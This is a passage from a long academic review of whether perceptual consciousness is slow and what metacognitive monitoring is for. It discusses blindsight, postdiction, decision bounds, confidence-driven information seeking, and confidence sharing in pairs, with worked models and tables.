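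Batters don't notice any such lag, but this is a weaker objection than it seems, because an experience can represent two events as simultaneous without occurring at the same time as either. Someone can write in the evening that the phone rang during breakfast. Similarly, the batter's experience of hitting the ball as it arrives could form shortly after the hit.

Other evidence for unconscious guidance doesn't depend on timing. Patient DF has damage to the ventral stream, which helps to identify objects. She has great difficulty seeing shapes, yet her hand movements seem to take account of them. For example, she could turn a card to fit through a slot but couldn't report the slot's angle. The usual interpretation is that a separate, dorsal stream guides the hand in real time without producing awareness. The proponents add that there is no reason for the discriminator to assess dorsal signals,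 because they must act quickly and are not used for planning.

The interpretation of DF's case is disputed, however. Schenk (2012) found no difference between her performance on perception and action tasks when she could not feel the objects she was reaching for. Touch may therefore have helped her calibrate her movements, in which case her success is weaker evidence of unconscious vision.

GY, the patient with blindsight, is a more revealing case. Persaud and Cowey (2008) showed him a striped pattern in the upper or lower part of his visual field and asked him to name the *opposite* location. He had no trouble on his good side. On his blind side he tended to name the pattern's actual location, and he made this mistake more often when the pattern's contrast was higher. Caution about reporting what he sees cannot easily explain this, because he had to name a location either way.

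Healthy people behave in a similar way with words they cannot consciously see. When they are shown "referee" and then asked to complete "ref" with a different word, they easily avoid "referee" if it appeared clearly. If it appeared too briefly for them to notice, they use it more often than they would by chance.

These results suggest that unconscious perception can trigger a response but cannot easily be combined with a rule such as "say the opposite". If awareness itself makes the difference, Rosenthal's doubts do not extend to perception. But GY's injury may have caused his errors and his lack of awareness separately, by keeping the signal from both the systems that apply rules and whatever produces awareness. The errors could then occur even if awareness plays no part in applying rules.

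The timing argument has a similar limit. It can show that awareness is too slow to serve some functions, but not that it serves any slower function, because awareness would arise just as late if it were a by-product of monitoring as it would if it were a useful part of it.

### Fast awareness that changes later

Postdiction shows that awareness is slow only if people were not aware of the first stimulus before the later event changed how they perceived it. Phillips rejects this assumption. He thinks awareness may begin quickly but be partial, and the brain may then add detail and correct errors as more information arrives. We detect that something is moving before we can tell what it is, and different features take different times to process, so there may be no single moment when a scene becomes conscious.

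The table compares the two accounts of a stream whose first line is offset to the right and whose opposite offset comes at 330 ms.

| Time since the first line | Slow account | Fast account with revision |
|---|---|---|
| 250 ms | No awareness of the stream yet | The lines look offset to the right |
| 600 ms | The lines look straight | The lines look straight, and the earlier appearance is lost |
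| When asked about the first offset | The person guesses | The person guesses |

Turner, Hogendoorn and Gwilliams, in *On the speed of conscious perception*, argue that no behavioural experiment can conclusively decide between such accounts. The proponents' evidence shows how long the brain keeps combining information, not when a person first becomes aware of it. Two systems could process the stream identically and give identical answers, and we could still disagree about which of their states were conscious. De Jong likewise thinks the proponents' reading of postdiction leads to a model of consciousness that is too discrete and serial.

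The proponents describe the fast account as an appeal to "overflow", the idea that people can have experiences they cannot report or reason about. Block, a philosopher who has defended this idea, acknowledges a methodological puzzle. To find out whether an unreportable state is conscious, we seem to need to already know whether consciousness requires the ability to report.

Their first argument against overflow is that it is ad hoc. Even Lamme, who believes in overflow when people are not attending, accepts that masking makes a shape truly invisible. In both the masking and the stream experiments, the person is looking at the right place, has nothing else to do, and is ready to press a button. Anyone who accepts that a mask prevents awareness at 70 ms but says that a vernier merely erases it at 450 ms needs a reason for treating the cases differently.

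Turner and colleagues suggest a possible reason. Nobody thinks awareness is instantaneous, so a supporter of fast awareness could hold that it takes about 150 ms. A mask at 70 ms would then prevent awareness, and a vernier at 450 ms would revise it. This reply is reasonable if there is independent evidence for the 150 ms figure.

The second argument uses an experiment by Cowan and Greenspahn (1995). A target appeared on the left and then, 100 ms later, on the right, which looks like continuous movement. On half the trials it appeared twice on the left, so people could not predict whether it would seem to move. They had to respond as quickly as possible either when it passed the midpoint or when it reached the end. If people first saw the target at the end and only later, through revision, saw it cross the middle, they should have responded sooner to the endpoint, but they responded equally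 quickly to both.

This result does not rule out fast awareness. Phillips points out that the brain might register movement at the same moment as the new position, before it has worked out where the movement took place. Turner and colleagues describe models in which the brain continually updates its best estimates of the present and the recent past together. Both estimates change at once when the second target appears, so these models also predict equal response times.

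Some evidence suggests that people can briefly use information that they later lose. In masking experiments by Lachter and colleagues, people were much better at telling whether a display contained a hidden target when they responded quickly than when they responded slowly. Phillips suggests that they may have been briefly aware of the target. The proponents could reply that unconscious vision drove the fast responses, but this would assume part of what they are trying to establish.

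Phillips also questions the evidence from cues that follow the stimulus. Proponents rely on a finding that such a cue mostly makes people guess less often, without making their judgements more precise, which suggests that it determines whether they see the patch at all. Phillips objects that the statistical model behind this finding is faulty, and thinks the cue more likely preserves a fading memory. Sugita and colleagues, who ran the Poggendorff experiment, themselves described the effect as a change to iconic memory, the brief visual memory that outlasts a stimulus.

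Other critics try to measure awareness more directly. Arstila and Railo (2026), in *Too slow to see?*, argue that awareness can emerge about 200 ms after a stimulus and guide behaviour, and that proponents of the slow account rely on rare effects. A review in *Inference* argues that the discrete version of that account is probably too slow, because it implies only about two conscious percepts per second. Recordings of brain activity have not settled the timing, because signals that predict whether someone will report a stimulus begin anywhere from 130 to 350 ms after it, and each might be a cause of awareness, awareness itself or one of its effects.

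Turner and colleagues suggest that evidence from speech and from people's confidence might help. Gwilliams and colleagues found that the brain takes about 450 ms to commit to one of two similar sounds, such as "b" and "p", which allows the rest of the word to influence the choice. This favours slow awareness, at least for speech. As for confidence, researchers assume that a stream whose offsets have cancelled looks the same as one that was always straight, but they have not checked whether people are equally confident about the two. In a well-known illusion, a single flash accompanied by two beeps looks like two flashes, but later studies found that people can often tell the illusory flash from a real one.

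In their reply to the commentaries, the proponents still hold that sensory horizons strongly constrain theories of consciousness. They also seem to treat fast accounts as an extension of the overflow idea. That description fits Phillips's version poorly, because he allows that people may briefly have access to what they later lose.

The slow account is possible but unproven. The experiments show that the brain can go on revising a percept for nearly half a second, and a monitor could use that time whether or not the person is already aware of something. But if being monitored is what makes a percept conscious, faster awareness requires a faster monitor, and the link with life on land becomes weaker. With a delay of 200 ms instead of 450 ms, a fish would need to detect a predator closing at 2 m/s from just over 0.4 m away, instead of 0.9 m, to have any time left. If fish detect predators at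 two body lengths, even fish a little over 20 cm long would have time left.

### The same functions without consciousness

Proponents of the view that perceptual consciousness evolved for model-based planning believe that it provides a stable picture of the world, which the brain then uses to run mostly unconscious simulations. Krakauer and Quilty-Dunn, in *Perceptual consciousness probably did not evolve for model-based planning*, reply that unconscious model-based planning probably does not exist. If they are right, perceptual consciousness must serve either conscious planning or some other function, and they argue that it serves another function.

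The brains of rats and people run through possible paths in a fraction of a second, but these sequences of activity count as planning only if the animal uses them to compare outcomes and choose. If they only strengthen memories, the evidence for unconscious planning is considerably weaker.

This objection affects monitoring as well as consciousness. If planning always requires deliberate thought, fewer animals plan, and fewer need to distinguish their plans from what they perceive. But a person who deliberately pictures a car coming round the corner still needs to know that no car is there. The objection also doesn't affect the uses of monitoring that don't involve planning, such as recognising an error or noticing that one's eyesight has worsened.

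Herzog and Doerig, whose experiments with verniers supply some of the best evidence for slow awareness, deny that it reveals what consciousness is for. They argue that planning and reality monitoring can run without consciousness. If so, the proponents' account may leave consciousness with no effects of its own. They also think that the account, like other current theories, tries to explain too much with a few factors.

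A defender of the identity can answer that a system with the right kind of monitor would be conscious, so nothing could do the monitoring without consciousness. But a few lines of software can compare a signal with its usual level of noise and label it "real" or "not real". The defender must either accept that such a program is conscious or say what else a monitor needs. In Lau's theory, the monitor's output must also feed a general system for forming beliefs and making decisions. But the more requirements like this the defender adds, the less clear it is that monitoring, and not the rest of the system, makes a percept conscious.

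The objection does not undermine evolutionary explanations of monitoring, since a monitor like observer A's prevents harmful mistakes whether or not it produces any experience.

Mazor complains that claims about consciousness are often untestable, and he also questions why people accept them. The proponents' theory implies that most fish have no conscious vision, which he notes is welcome news for people who eat seafood. In one study he cites, people attributed fewer mental capacities to sheep and cows if they expected to eat meat later than if they expected to eat fruit. He argues that when evidence cannot settle which animals are conscious, theories may succeed partly because they justify what people already do.

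This bias is a reason to want stronger evidence before denying that fish have experiences. It doesn't show that the theory is false, and Mazor acknowledges that there may be good reasons to favour it. Claims about monitoring are less prone to the bias, because a fish's behaviour can provide evidence against them.

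## Does monitoring decide when to look again, act or learn?

Monitoring perception can benefit an animal only by changing what the animal does. A monitor that detects a poor view could prompt a second look, delay a risky action, or change how the brain interprets similar views in future. On this account, monitoring evolved to control behaviour and would have been useful even to animals that never imagined anything.

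### Hamlet's problem

The philosopher Jerry Fodor pointed out that someone who wants to believe only what the evidence supports could go on weighing hypotheses forever. He called the difficulty of knowing when to stop thinking "Hamlet's problem". According to the sensory-horizons argument, the same problem arises in perception. An animal that notices a predator only at close range has to react at once, but one that sees it 100 metres away can wait, turn its head or move its eyes. Each extra moment improves its evidence but leaves it less time to act.

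The proponents suggest that a monitor ends the search once the signal is far enough above the noise, and that the brain then settles on one interpretation of the scene and uses it for planning. If they are right, the rapid simulations the brain runs before a choice should begin only when the animal is confident enough of what it sees.

### What another look is worth

Suppose the walker in the fog has a d′ of 1 for each look, and a person is there half the time. If the errors in successive looks are independent, n looks together have a d′ of √n. The walker is right 69% of the time after one look, 76% after two and 84% after four. The second look adds seven percentage points, while the third and fourth together add only eight. The gains are smaller still if the same patch of fog obscures the view on every look.

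The walker could decide in advance how many looks to take, or could stop as soon as confidence is high enough. To compare these rules, measure the evidence in each look from the midpoint between the two curves, in units of noise, so that positive values favour a person. With a d′ of 1, the walker's confidence in the better-supported answer is

confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(−|total evidence|))

If the first look yields 0.4, confidence is 60%. If the second yields 0.8, the total rises to 1.2 and confidence to 77%. In the table, as before, a right act earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 2. Each look also loses 0.1 points.

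| Rule | Average number of looks | Correct | Average points per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always one look | 1 | 69% | −0.03 |
| Always two looks | 2 | 76% | 0.08 |
| Always four looks | 4 | 84% | 0.12 |
| Stop when confidence reaches 75% | 2.6 | 84% | 0.27 |

Four is the best fixed number of looks under these assumptions, but stopping once confident earns more than twice as much. A third of the time, the first look is clear enough to end the search. The walker takes fewer looks on those occasions and more on the ambiguous ones.

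### Stopping without a monitor

The walker's confidence reaches 75% exactly when the total evidence reaches 1.1 in either direction. A circuit that added up the evidence and stopped at 1.1 would therefore make the same choices at the same moments without representing its own reliability. Psychologists call this bounded accumulation, and it is the simplest alternative to the control account.

An accumulator can also supply a confidence rating. *Perceptual confidence judgments reflect self-consistency* describes a popular model in which two accumulators, one for each answer, race towards a boundary.

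The first process to reach the boundary determines the choice, and the loser's distance from the boundary serves as the confidence. Fitted to the paper's data, the model reproduced the faster and more precise responses that people gave on confident trials. In this model, confidence results from the race but plays no part in ending it.

A fixed bound works badly when the noise changes. Suppose the noise doubles while the average evidence stays the same. A total of 1.1 now justifies only 57% confidence, but the circuit still stops when it reaches that bound. It takes 1.7 looks on average and is right about 65% of the time. An observer who recognised the extra noise would wait until the total reached 4.4, which justifies 75% confidence.

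In an experiment by Zylberberg and colleagues, noisier displays made people and monkeys decide faster and with more confidence. The researchers derived the same pattern from a bounded accumulation model, in which evidence builds up until it reaches a bound that triggers a decision. Keeping the bounds fixed as noise increases would explain both effects. This favours the rival account over monitoring, since a good monitor would have made the participants slow down.

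The proponents accept that looking again under uncertainty is not in itself evidence of metacognition, and that a brain could set its bound in other ways. For example, ordinary reward learning could raise the bound after serious errors. There would be better evidence for a monitor if observers used their own reliability to decide when to stop, in cases where neither the scene nor past rewards could have guided them.

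### Stopping at a chosen level of accuracy

In *Confidence controls perceptual evidence accumulation*, Balsdon, Wyart and Mamassian (2020) asked 20 people to watch a series of striped patches, shown four per second, and decide which of two overlapping categories the tilts came from. In one session, people had to respond when they thought they had a 70%, 85% or 90% chance of being right.

| Target | Actually correct | Typical number of patches viewed |
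|---|---|---|
| 70% | 72% | 6.5 |
| 85% | 80% | 11.5 |
| 90% | 82% | 15 |

People moved their bounds in the right direction but not far enough. The researchers measured each person's move as a fraction of the move they needed, given the noise in their judgements. On another day, the same people rated their confidence in similar decisions. Those with higher metacognitive efficiency had adjusted their bounds better, and general skill at the task did not explain the link.

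A single fixed bound cannot produce these results, because people changed their bounds on request. But the instructions practically told them to consult their confidence, and they may not consult it when nobody mentions a probability. Balsdon and colleagues leave it to future work to test whether confidence causes the adjustment.

Another part of the experiment supports both accounts. The researchers replayed trials on which people had earlier chosen when to respond, sometimes with two fewer patches and sometimes with four more. Losing two patches lowered d′ from 1.50 to 1.01, but gaining four did not significantly improve it. People seemed to have decided early and ignored the remaining patches. Their pupils usually widened around the moment of response, but with extra patches they widened two to four seconds before it. *Separable neural signatures of confidence during perceptual decisions*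 (2021) used the same conditions and likewise found that the last four patches did not significantly help predict people's choices.

Bounded accumulation predicts this premature stopping, but Balsdon and colleagues found no sign that confidence stopped accumulating at the same point. Similarly, *Evidence accumulation in the pre-supplementary motor area and insula drives confidence* (2025) reports that in 13 of 15 patients, models that kept gathering evidence after the decision fitted better than models that stopped at the bound. The models read out confidence an average of 0.3 seconds after the choice, and confidence better separated right answers from wrong ones in patients with later readouts.

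These findings count against accumulator models that base confidence on the state of the accumulators when the choice is made. They also challenge the idea that monitoring decides when to stop looking, because confidence that forms after a choice cannot have ended the search that led to it. Balsdon and colleagues propose that the confidence process sets the bound while evidence is still arriving, and that it may keep accumulating evidence after the bound is reached. Confidence that forms after the choice could still control whether to look again.

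### Asking for another look

Low confidence usually accompanies poor accuracy, so it is hard to tell which of them prompts a second look. Desender, Boldt and Yeung separated the two in *Subjective Confidence Predicts Information Seeking in Decision Making* (2018) by matching accuracy between displays with weak evidence and displays with variable evidence. The 20 participants were less confident about the variable displays and asked for further information about them more often. A preregistered replication with 50 people gave the same result.

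A follow-up experiment makes it less likely that people had simply learned to respond to a feature of the display, asking again when it looked mixed. In *A Postdecisional Neural Marker of Confidence Predicts Information-Seeking in Decision-Making*, Desender, Murphy and colleagues (2019) flashed eight coloured shapes and asked whether their average colour was more red or more blue. People could then pay 1 point to see an easier version before giving a final answer, which earned 5 points if right and lost 5 if wrong. Paying was worthwhile only if the second look raised the chance of being right by more than ten percentage points. The 15 people in the analysis paid on 43% of trials on average, though individuals ranged from 2% to 94%.

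The researchers trained a computer program to tell high from low confidence in recordings of brain activity, using trials where nobody could ask for a second look. The program then predicted who would ask for one on other trials, from activity about 350 to 700 milliseconds after the first response. It still did so after the researchers removed the effects of the colours' average and variability. But one result fits the account poorly. People again asked for a second look more often at the variable displays than at equally difficult weak ones, although this time their confidence in the two did not differ. Something besides reported confidence must have contributed, perhaps how slowly they had responded.

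Other studies link confidence to behaviour across more than one choice. *Controllability boosts neural and cognitive signatures of changes-of-mind in uncertain environments* (2022) found that seeking information was associated with lower confidence when people controlled what they sampled. *Confidence Is the Bridge between Multi-stage Decisions* (2016) found that confidence in one decision affected how people balanced speed against accuracy in the next, though the analysis included only three people. An accumulator that resets after each choice could not produce this effect, because confidence has to carry over to the next decision.

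If confidence controls the search for information, errors in confidence should cause errors in searching. *Information search under uncertainty across transdiagnostic psychopathology and healthy ageing* (2024) notes that underconfident people might search too much and overconfident people too little, but that few studies have tested this directly. In *Metacognition and diagnostic decision-making* (2026), a study of overconfidence in diagnosis, people with a brief exposure to relevant knowledge sought further information less often than people with none (by 15 percentage points) and people with longer exposure (by 22 points).

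### Monkeys that kept searching

Some evidence comes from animals, which cannot rate their confidence in words. In *Visual instrumental learning in blindsight monkeys*, Kato, Zeghbib and colleagues (2021) studied two monkeys with damage to the primary visual cortex on one side. Each monkey moved its eyes around a blank screen to find an unmarked target area. When its gaze entered the area, a visual cue appeared at the left or right edge of the screen, and juice followed two seconds later if its gaze had stayed in the area long enough.

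The monkeys stopped searching and looked elsewhere when the cue fell in the intact half of their visual field, but kept searching around the target when it fell in the affected half. Kato and colleagues infer that in the affected half the monkeys were less confident of having found the target. Yet they still used the cue to learn where the target was. They found it faster with practice, and they failed to learn its location when the researchers omitted the cue, even though they still got the juice.

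The cue therefore reached the systems for learning without reliably ending the search, as one would expect if stopping depends on a monitor that the damage has cut off. But the cue's signal may simply have been too weak to stop the search, yet strong enough to support learning over many trials. *Early postlesional visuomotor capacity after V1 damage in the macaque* gives this explanation some support, reporting that three to four weeks after similar damage, two monkeys rarely made correct eye movements to targets that appeared without warning in the affected field. To rule out a weak signal, researchers would have to weaken the cue on the intact side until the monkeys learned equally well from cues on both sides. Another possibility is that a visible light at the edge of a blank screen draws the eyes away from the target by itself.

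### Learning without feedback

Confidence might also help an animal learn when nothing tells it whether it was right. Guggenmos, Wilbertz and colleagues (2016), in *Mesolimbic confidence signals guide perceptual learning in the absence of external feedback*, trained 29 people to judge the tilt of faint striped patches. They received no feedback, but the contrast they needed fell from 8.6% to 7.7% over the training session. They improved only for the reference angle they had practised, and the effect was still detectable ten weeks later.

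In the researchers' model, detectors for each tilt feed into units that represent the two answers, and confidence takes the place of reward in adjusting the connections:

confidence prediction error = current confidence − expected confidence

change in connection = learning rate × confidence prediction error × detector activity × answer-unit activity

If a person expects to be 60% confident but is 90% confident, the error is +0.3 and the connections that were just active grow stronger. If the person is only 40% confident, the error is −0.2 and those connections weaken. Activity in reward-related areas deep in the brain followed these errors, and how closely it did so predicted how much each person learned. *The value of confidence* (2022) reports that several brain-scanning studies found such signals in the regions that respond to unexpected rewards.

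A learner of this kind would strengthen its confident mistakes along with its correct answers, so it should learn better if it is more confident when right than when wrong. Hainguerlot, Vergnaud and de Gardelle (2018), in *Metacognitive ability predicts learning cue-stimulus associations in the absence of external feedback*, tested this with 65 people who judged which of two circles contained more dots. Before each display they saw one of three shapes. One meant the left circle would be correct 75% of the time, another meant the same for the right, and the third was uninformative. Metacognitive efficiency, measured in a separate session, averaged 0.97 among the 35 people who worked out what all three shapes meant and 0.76 among the rest.

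Confidence could help someone learn how often a shape predicts "left". If the true figure is 75%, someone who is right on 71% of trials will answer "left" after that shape only about 60% of the time, because errors dilute the pattern. By giving less weight to answers that are probably wrong, they can get closer to the true figure. But they could do this without monitoring themselves, because a first-order representation such as "an 80% chance that the left circle has more dots" already contains the necessary weight.

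The study cannot exclude that possibility, and its results are modest. The difference between the groups was only just significant (p = 0.04), and metacognitive efficiency did not correlate with how closely people's answers followed the shapes. *Distinct basal ganglia contributions to learning from implicit and explicit value signals* (2024) adds that people can improve through mere exposure to a stimulus. Confidence could plausibly guide learning, but the case that it must be confidence about one's own perception is weaker than the case that monitoring perception helps decide when to look again.

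### Modelling attention in order to control it

Michael Graziano's attention schema theory also explains a higher-order representation by its role in control. The brain keeps a simplified model of the body, which helps it move the arms. Graziano proposes that it also keeps one of its own attention, because it can direct attention better if it represents where attention is now and how it is likely to shift.

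In *The attention schema theory in a neural network agent* (2021), Wilterson and Graziano tested the idea with an artificial agent that had to move a spotlight of attention to track and catch a ball. The agent learned the task when it had a representation of the state of its own attention. Without one, it did much worse, although its other inputs contained enough information in principle. In *Computational characterization of the role of an attention schema in controlling visuospatial attention* (2024), Piefke and colleagues gave a similar agent spare capacity to use while learning. The agent used more of this capacity to keep track of its attention when doing so was harder.

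These results show that a higher-order representation can improve control in a system that has no need to communicate or to tell perception from imagination. But an attention schema represents where attention is, and it need not assess how good the resulting view is. In thick fog, for example, an animal may attend to the right place and still see poorly. Both kinds of information would help it make good use of a second look.

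### Which use came first?

According to the sensory-horizons argument, reality monitoring may have come first. A mechanism that already separated perception from simulation by comparing signals with noise could later have come to control when the search for evidence ends.

The reverse order requires fewer earlier abilities. Any animal that can take a second look has to trade accuracy against time, whether or not it can imagine anything. Even a fish in water faces this trade-off when it inspects a patch of coral for shelter. If underwater visibility varied from day to day, a fixed decision bound would work badly, and selection could favour tracking the noise in the fish's vision. A brain that later began to simulate could have reused that estimate and added cues such as voluntary control.

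If confidence had evolved from a reality monitor, people's confidence ratings might carry some information about whether a signal came from outside. In the experiment by Dijkstra, Mazor and Fleming, the ratings carried no such information. This result fits better with a control system that never tracked the source of its signals, or with two mechanisms that evolved separately. However, ratings from living people are weak evidence about what evolved first.

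## Is monitoring for telling others how sure we are?

A confidence rating is a message to another person. Someone who lives alone can benefit from noticing that they had a poor view, but has no reason to say so. Several researchers have therefore proposed that people can describe their own reliability because this helps them cooperate. Their proposals differ in how much of our monitoring they are meant to explain.

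### Implicit and explicit metacognition

A skilled typist slows down slightly after hitting a wrong key. The typist can also report the mistake, and experiments can separate what affects the slowing from what affects the report. In *Knowing Ourselves Together*, Heyes, Bang and colleagues (2020) class the slowing as implicit metacognition, which is automatic and continues when the person is busy with something else. They class the report as explicit metacognition, which is conscious and depends on working memory, the small amount of information a person can keep in mind at once, so a demanding second task interferes with it.

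In *Supra-personal cognitive control and metacognition*, Shea, Boldt and colleagues (2014) propose that implicit metacognition controls processes within one mind and explicit metacognition coordinates several minds. A brain can learn to use its own signals, such as disagreement among its visual neurons, to decide how far to rely on sight, but it has no such access to another brain's signals. If two hunters glimpse a rabbit in different places, they can choose well between them only if each can tell the other how well they saw it.

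Shea and colleagues count a control process as metacognitive only if it uses a representation of some property of a mental process, but they require little of that representation. By their definition, a brain that relies less on sight when its visual neurons disagree is using implicit metacognition. The weighting of sight and touch in the cup example could qualify too, even though a simple sum of spikes can produce it. Their definition makes it easier to conclude that implicit metacognition is widespread among animals.

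Their modest claim is that people use explicit metacognition when they coordinate with others. Their bolder claim is that it evolved for this purpose, and that people only later began to use it to control their own behaviour. They predict that people doing an unfamiliar task together will do worse if they cannot tell each other how sure they are. They acknowledge that the evidence so far is limited.

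One difficulty for the social account is that people can share uncertainty without describing their own minds. "There's probably a rabbit by the tree" is about the rabbit, but a listener learns much the same from it as from "I'm fairly sure I saw a rabbit". "I'm not wearing my glasses" is more informative, because it affects how far the listener should trust everything else the speaker saw. The social account would be stronger if people were good at telling each other how reliable their senses are, as well as how likely things are.

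### Deciding together

In *Optimally interacting minds*, Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2010) tested how well pairs of people combine what they see. On each trial, both people saw two displays, one after the other, each with six striped patches in a ring and each lasting 85 milliseconds. One patch in one display had slightly higher contrast than the rest, and each person privately chose the display that contained it. If they disagreed, they had to settle on a joint answer. *Joint perceptual decision-making* adds that the pairs sat in a darkened room in front of separate screens and could talk for as long as they liked.

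| Experiment | Pairs | What the pairs could do | Pair compared with its better member |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | Talk, then learn the right answer | Better |
| 2 | 11 | The same, but with noise secretly added to one person's images, both or neither | Better when the images were equally clear, no reliable gain when they were not |
| 3 | 14 | See each other's choices and learn the right answer, but not talk | No better |
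| 4 | 11 | Talk, but never learn the right answer | Better |

In the third experiment, the computer picked one member of the pair at random to settle each disagreement. The pair could have learned from feedback which of them was usually right, but not who had the better view on a particular trial. They could learn that by talking, and the fourth experiment shows that talking helped even when nobody told them whether they were right.

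### The confidence-sharing rule

Bahrami and colleagues explain these results with a model of what partners tell each other. Let c be the true difference in contrast between the displays at the position of the odd patch, positive if that patch is in the second display. Each person perceives c plus noise with standard deviation σ. Sensitivity, s, equals 1/σ in suitable units.

Suppose each person communicates only how large the perceived difference is relative to their own noise, x/σ. This message has an average of c × s and a standard deviation of 1. The pair adds the two messages and chooses the second display if the total is positive. If the two people's noise is independent, the total has

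mean = c × (s₁ + s₂), standard deviation = √2

so the sensitivity of the pair is

s(pair) = (s₁ + s₂) / √2

The table compares this rule with the three alternatives that the researchers considered.

| Sensitivities of the two people | Toss a coin when they disagree | Always follow the better member | Share confidence | Share the signal and its noise separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
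| 1 and 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.06 | 1.12 |
| 1 and 0.3 | 0.65 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.04 |

Sharing confidence makes the last pair worse than its stronger member alone, because the weaker member's message contains as much noise as the stronger member's but much less signal. If the stronger member has a sensitivity of 1 and the weaker member has a sensitivity of s, the pair does better than the stronger member only when (1 + s)/√2 is greater than 1. The weaker member therefore needs more than √2 − 1, or about 0.41, of the stronger member's sensitivity.

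The pair could avoid this loss by multiplying each message by the sender's sensitivity before adding them. Their joint sensitivity would then be √(s₁² + s₂²), which is never below the better member's. But they would have to know how reliable each person's vision was, separately from how sure each person felt on that trial.

The results of the second experiment fitted the confidence-sharing rule. When one person had less than 0.4 times the other's sensitivity, most pairs did worse than the better member alone. Sharing the signal and its noise separately would have produced better results, though Bahrami and colleagues acknowledge that people might have shared both and combined them badly. The noise in the images also changed at random from trial to trial without warning, so people had little chance to learn whose were worse.

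In a follow-up, *What failure in collective decision-making tells us about metacognition*, Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2012) removed that difficulty by giving the noisy images to the same person throughout and telling both people after every trial who had been right. The pairs who talked still did worse than their better member. Other pairs, who could not talk but showed their confidence by moving a marker up to five steps along a line, did about as well as their better member. The researchers suggest that people in conversation tend to assume their partner is as reliable as they are. When both people saw equally clear images, however, only the talking pairs reliably beat their better member.

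People take some account of each other's credibility. *Does interaction matter?* reports that adopting the more confident partner's answer is as accurate as interacting when partners are about equally reliable, but less accurate when they are not. Even so, the 2012 result fits poorly with the idea that explicit monitoring evolved to tell others how reliable one's perception is. The pairs did well when a rough statement of likelihood was enough, but badly when they needed to recognise that one person's vision was worse.

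### Why be honest about confidence?

The rule also assumes that both people report their confidence honestly. If they share the reward, they have good reason to, because the one who exaggerates loses as much as the partner does. Suppose both have a sensitivity of 1, but one of them always doubles the confidence they report. The pair's sensitivity falls from 1.41 to 3/√5, or 1.34. If that person multiplies it by ten instead, the pair's sensitivity falls to 1.09, barely better than either of them alone.

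It is different when someone gains from being believed whether or not they are right. Honesty can then survive if listeners remember mistakes. Suppose being believed is worth 1 point to a speaker, and every confident claim that proves wrong costs L points in lost trust. Claiming to be sure pays only if

1 > (1 − p) × L

where p is the speaker's chance of being right. With L = 5, a speaker who is 90% likely to be right gains by claiming to be sure, while one who is 60% likely to be right loses. Any L between 2.5 and 10 separates them in this way. Below 2.5 both should claim to be sure, so the claim tells a listener nothing.

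This kind of honesty requires listeners to find out who was right and to deal with the same speakers again. Shea and colleagues cite evidence that people do track accuracy. When mock jurors decide whether to trust a witness, they consider both how confident the witness is and how well that confidence matches the witness's accuracy. Our ancestors mostly lived in small groups where people met repeatedly, which would have helped. But some claims about a distant animal or a noise at night would have been impossible to check.

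Partners also need to use the same scale. *Interpersonal alignment of neural evidence accumulation to social exchange of confidence* notes that the same words or numbers can stand for very different levels of uncertainty in different people. One remedy is confidence matching, in which partners' ratings move closer together. *How trait confidence and communication shape dyadic decision outcomes and confidence matching* (Blanchard, Aidman and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which a computer always adopted the more confident partner's answer. Partners' ratings became more alike than when they worked alone. Matching worked best when partners had similar ability. When their abilities differed, it hid a difference in confidence that could have shown whose judgement was better.

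Blanchard and colleagues gave general-knowledge tests to 105 pairs. Partners' confidence converged quickly whether they talked or only saw each other's answers and ratings. Accuracy improved most when they talked, but the amount of convergence predicted improvement only when they did not. People who talk can ask for reasons, so they may depend less on a common confidence scale. Convergence can also make a pair more confident without making it more accurate, because the less confident partner usually moves further than the more confident one. *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks* (2025) cites earlier work in which joint decisions increased errors more in overconfident pairs than in well-calibrated ones.

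### Overconfidence without an audience

Selection might distort confidence even when nobody else hears about it. Johnson and Fowler (2009), in *The Evolution of Overconfidence*, modelled two individuals who can each claim a resource worth r. If only one claims it, that one gets it free. If both do, they fight, each pays a cost c, and the stronger wins. An individual's expected gain is

E = P(win a fight) × (r − c) − P(lose a fight) × c + P(claim unopposed) × r

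Each individual claims the resource if it believes it is stronger than its rival. It overestimates or underestimates its rival's strength by ε, with equal probability, and it may also misjudge its own strength by a fixed amount k. A positive k is overconfidence. Which populations can persist depends on the ratio of benefit to cost.

| r/c | Populations that can persist |
|---|---|
| Above 3/2 | Overconfident individuals only, with k = ε |
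| Between 1/3 and 3/2 | A mixture of overconfident and underconfident individuals, or unbiased ones if ε is small enough |
| Below 1/3 | Underconfident individuals or, with moderate ε, a mixture of unbiased and very underconfident ones |

When the errors followed a bell curve instead, overconfidence was the better strategy if r/c was above about 0.7, and underconfidence was better below that. Accurate self-assessment was stable only at a single value of r/c. The best level of bias grew with uncertainty about rivals.

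Overconfidence helps here partly because individuals follow a crude rule, claiming the resource only if they think they are stronger than their rival. If the value of the resource (r) is 3 and the cost of fighting (c) is 1, claiming is worthwhile even when a fight is certain, as long as the chance of winning exceeds one third. An unbiased individual that thinks it is weaker stays out even then, while an overconfident one claims more often. An individual with accurate beliefs could also claim more often by lowering its criterion, much as a deer can bolt at faint rustles without believing that each is a wolf. Johnson and Fowler reply that the biased rule requires much less calculation.

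The model shows that selection need not produce good calibration. A constant bias would do little damage to metacognitive sensitivity, however, and a listener who knew the bias could correct for it. The model does not show that people exaggerate what they have seen to persuade others, because it is about fighting ability and its individuals send no signals.

### Learning to interpret one's own doubts

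Heyes and colleagues argue that explicit metacognition is largely a product of culture. On their view, people learn to assess their own minds from other people, much as they learn to read, whereas natural selection acting on genes shaped vision. Useful methods of self-assessment could then spread because people learn them from those who use them well. They accept that genes also contribute, and that infants may inherit a core capacity for implicit metacognition.

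They divide the skill into distinguishing uncertainty from other feelings, working out what it means, and expressing it in a way others understand. The first part is harder than it sounds. In one experiment they cite, flashing a disgusted face changed people's confidence in an unrelated perceptual task. In another, drugs that block noradrenaline, a chemical involved in arousal, improved metacognitive sensitivity. A child might likewise need help telling uncertainty about whether they saw a bear from fear of the bear.

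The best evidence for learning is about how people interpret their feelings, such as the feeling that a statement is easy to process. People usually take such a statement as more likely to be true. But after they encountered false statements that were easy to process and true ones that were hard, they began to treat ease as a sign of falsity. Social feedback on confidence in a perceptual task also improved people's calibration in a memory task, so what they learned was not limited to one kind of question. In a randomised study, people trained in mindfulness meditation later showed greater metacognitive sensitivity for memory than people who received advice on nutrition.

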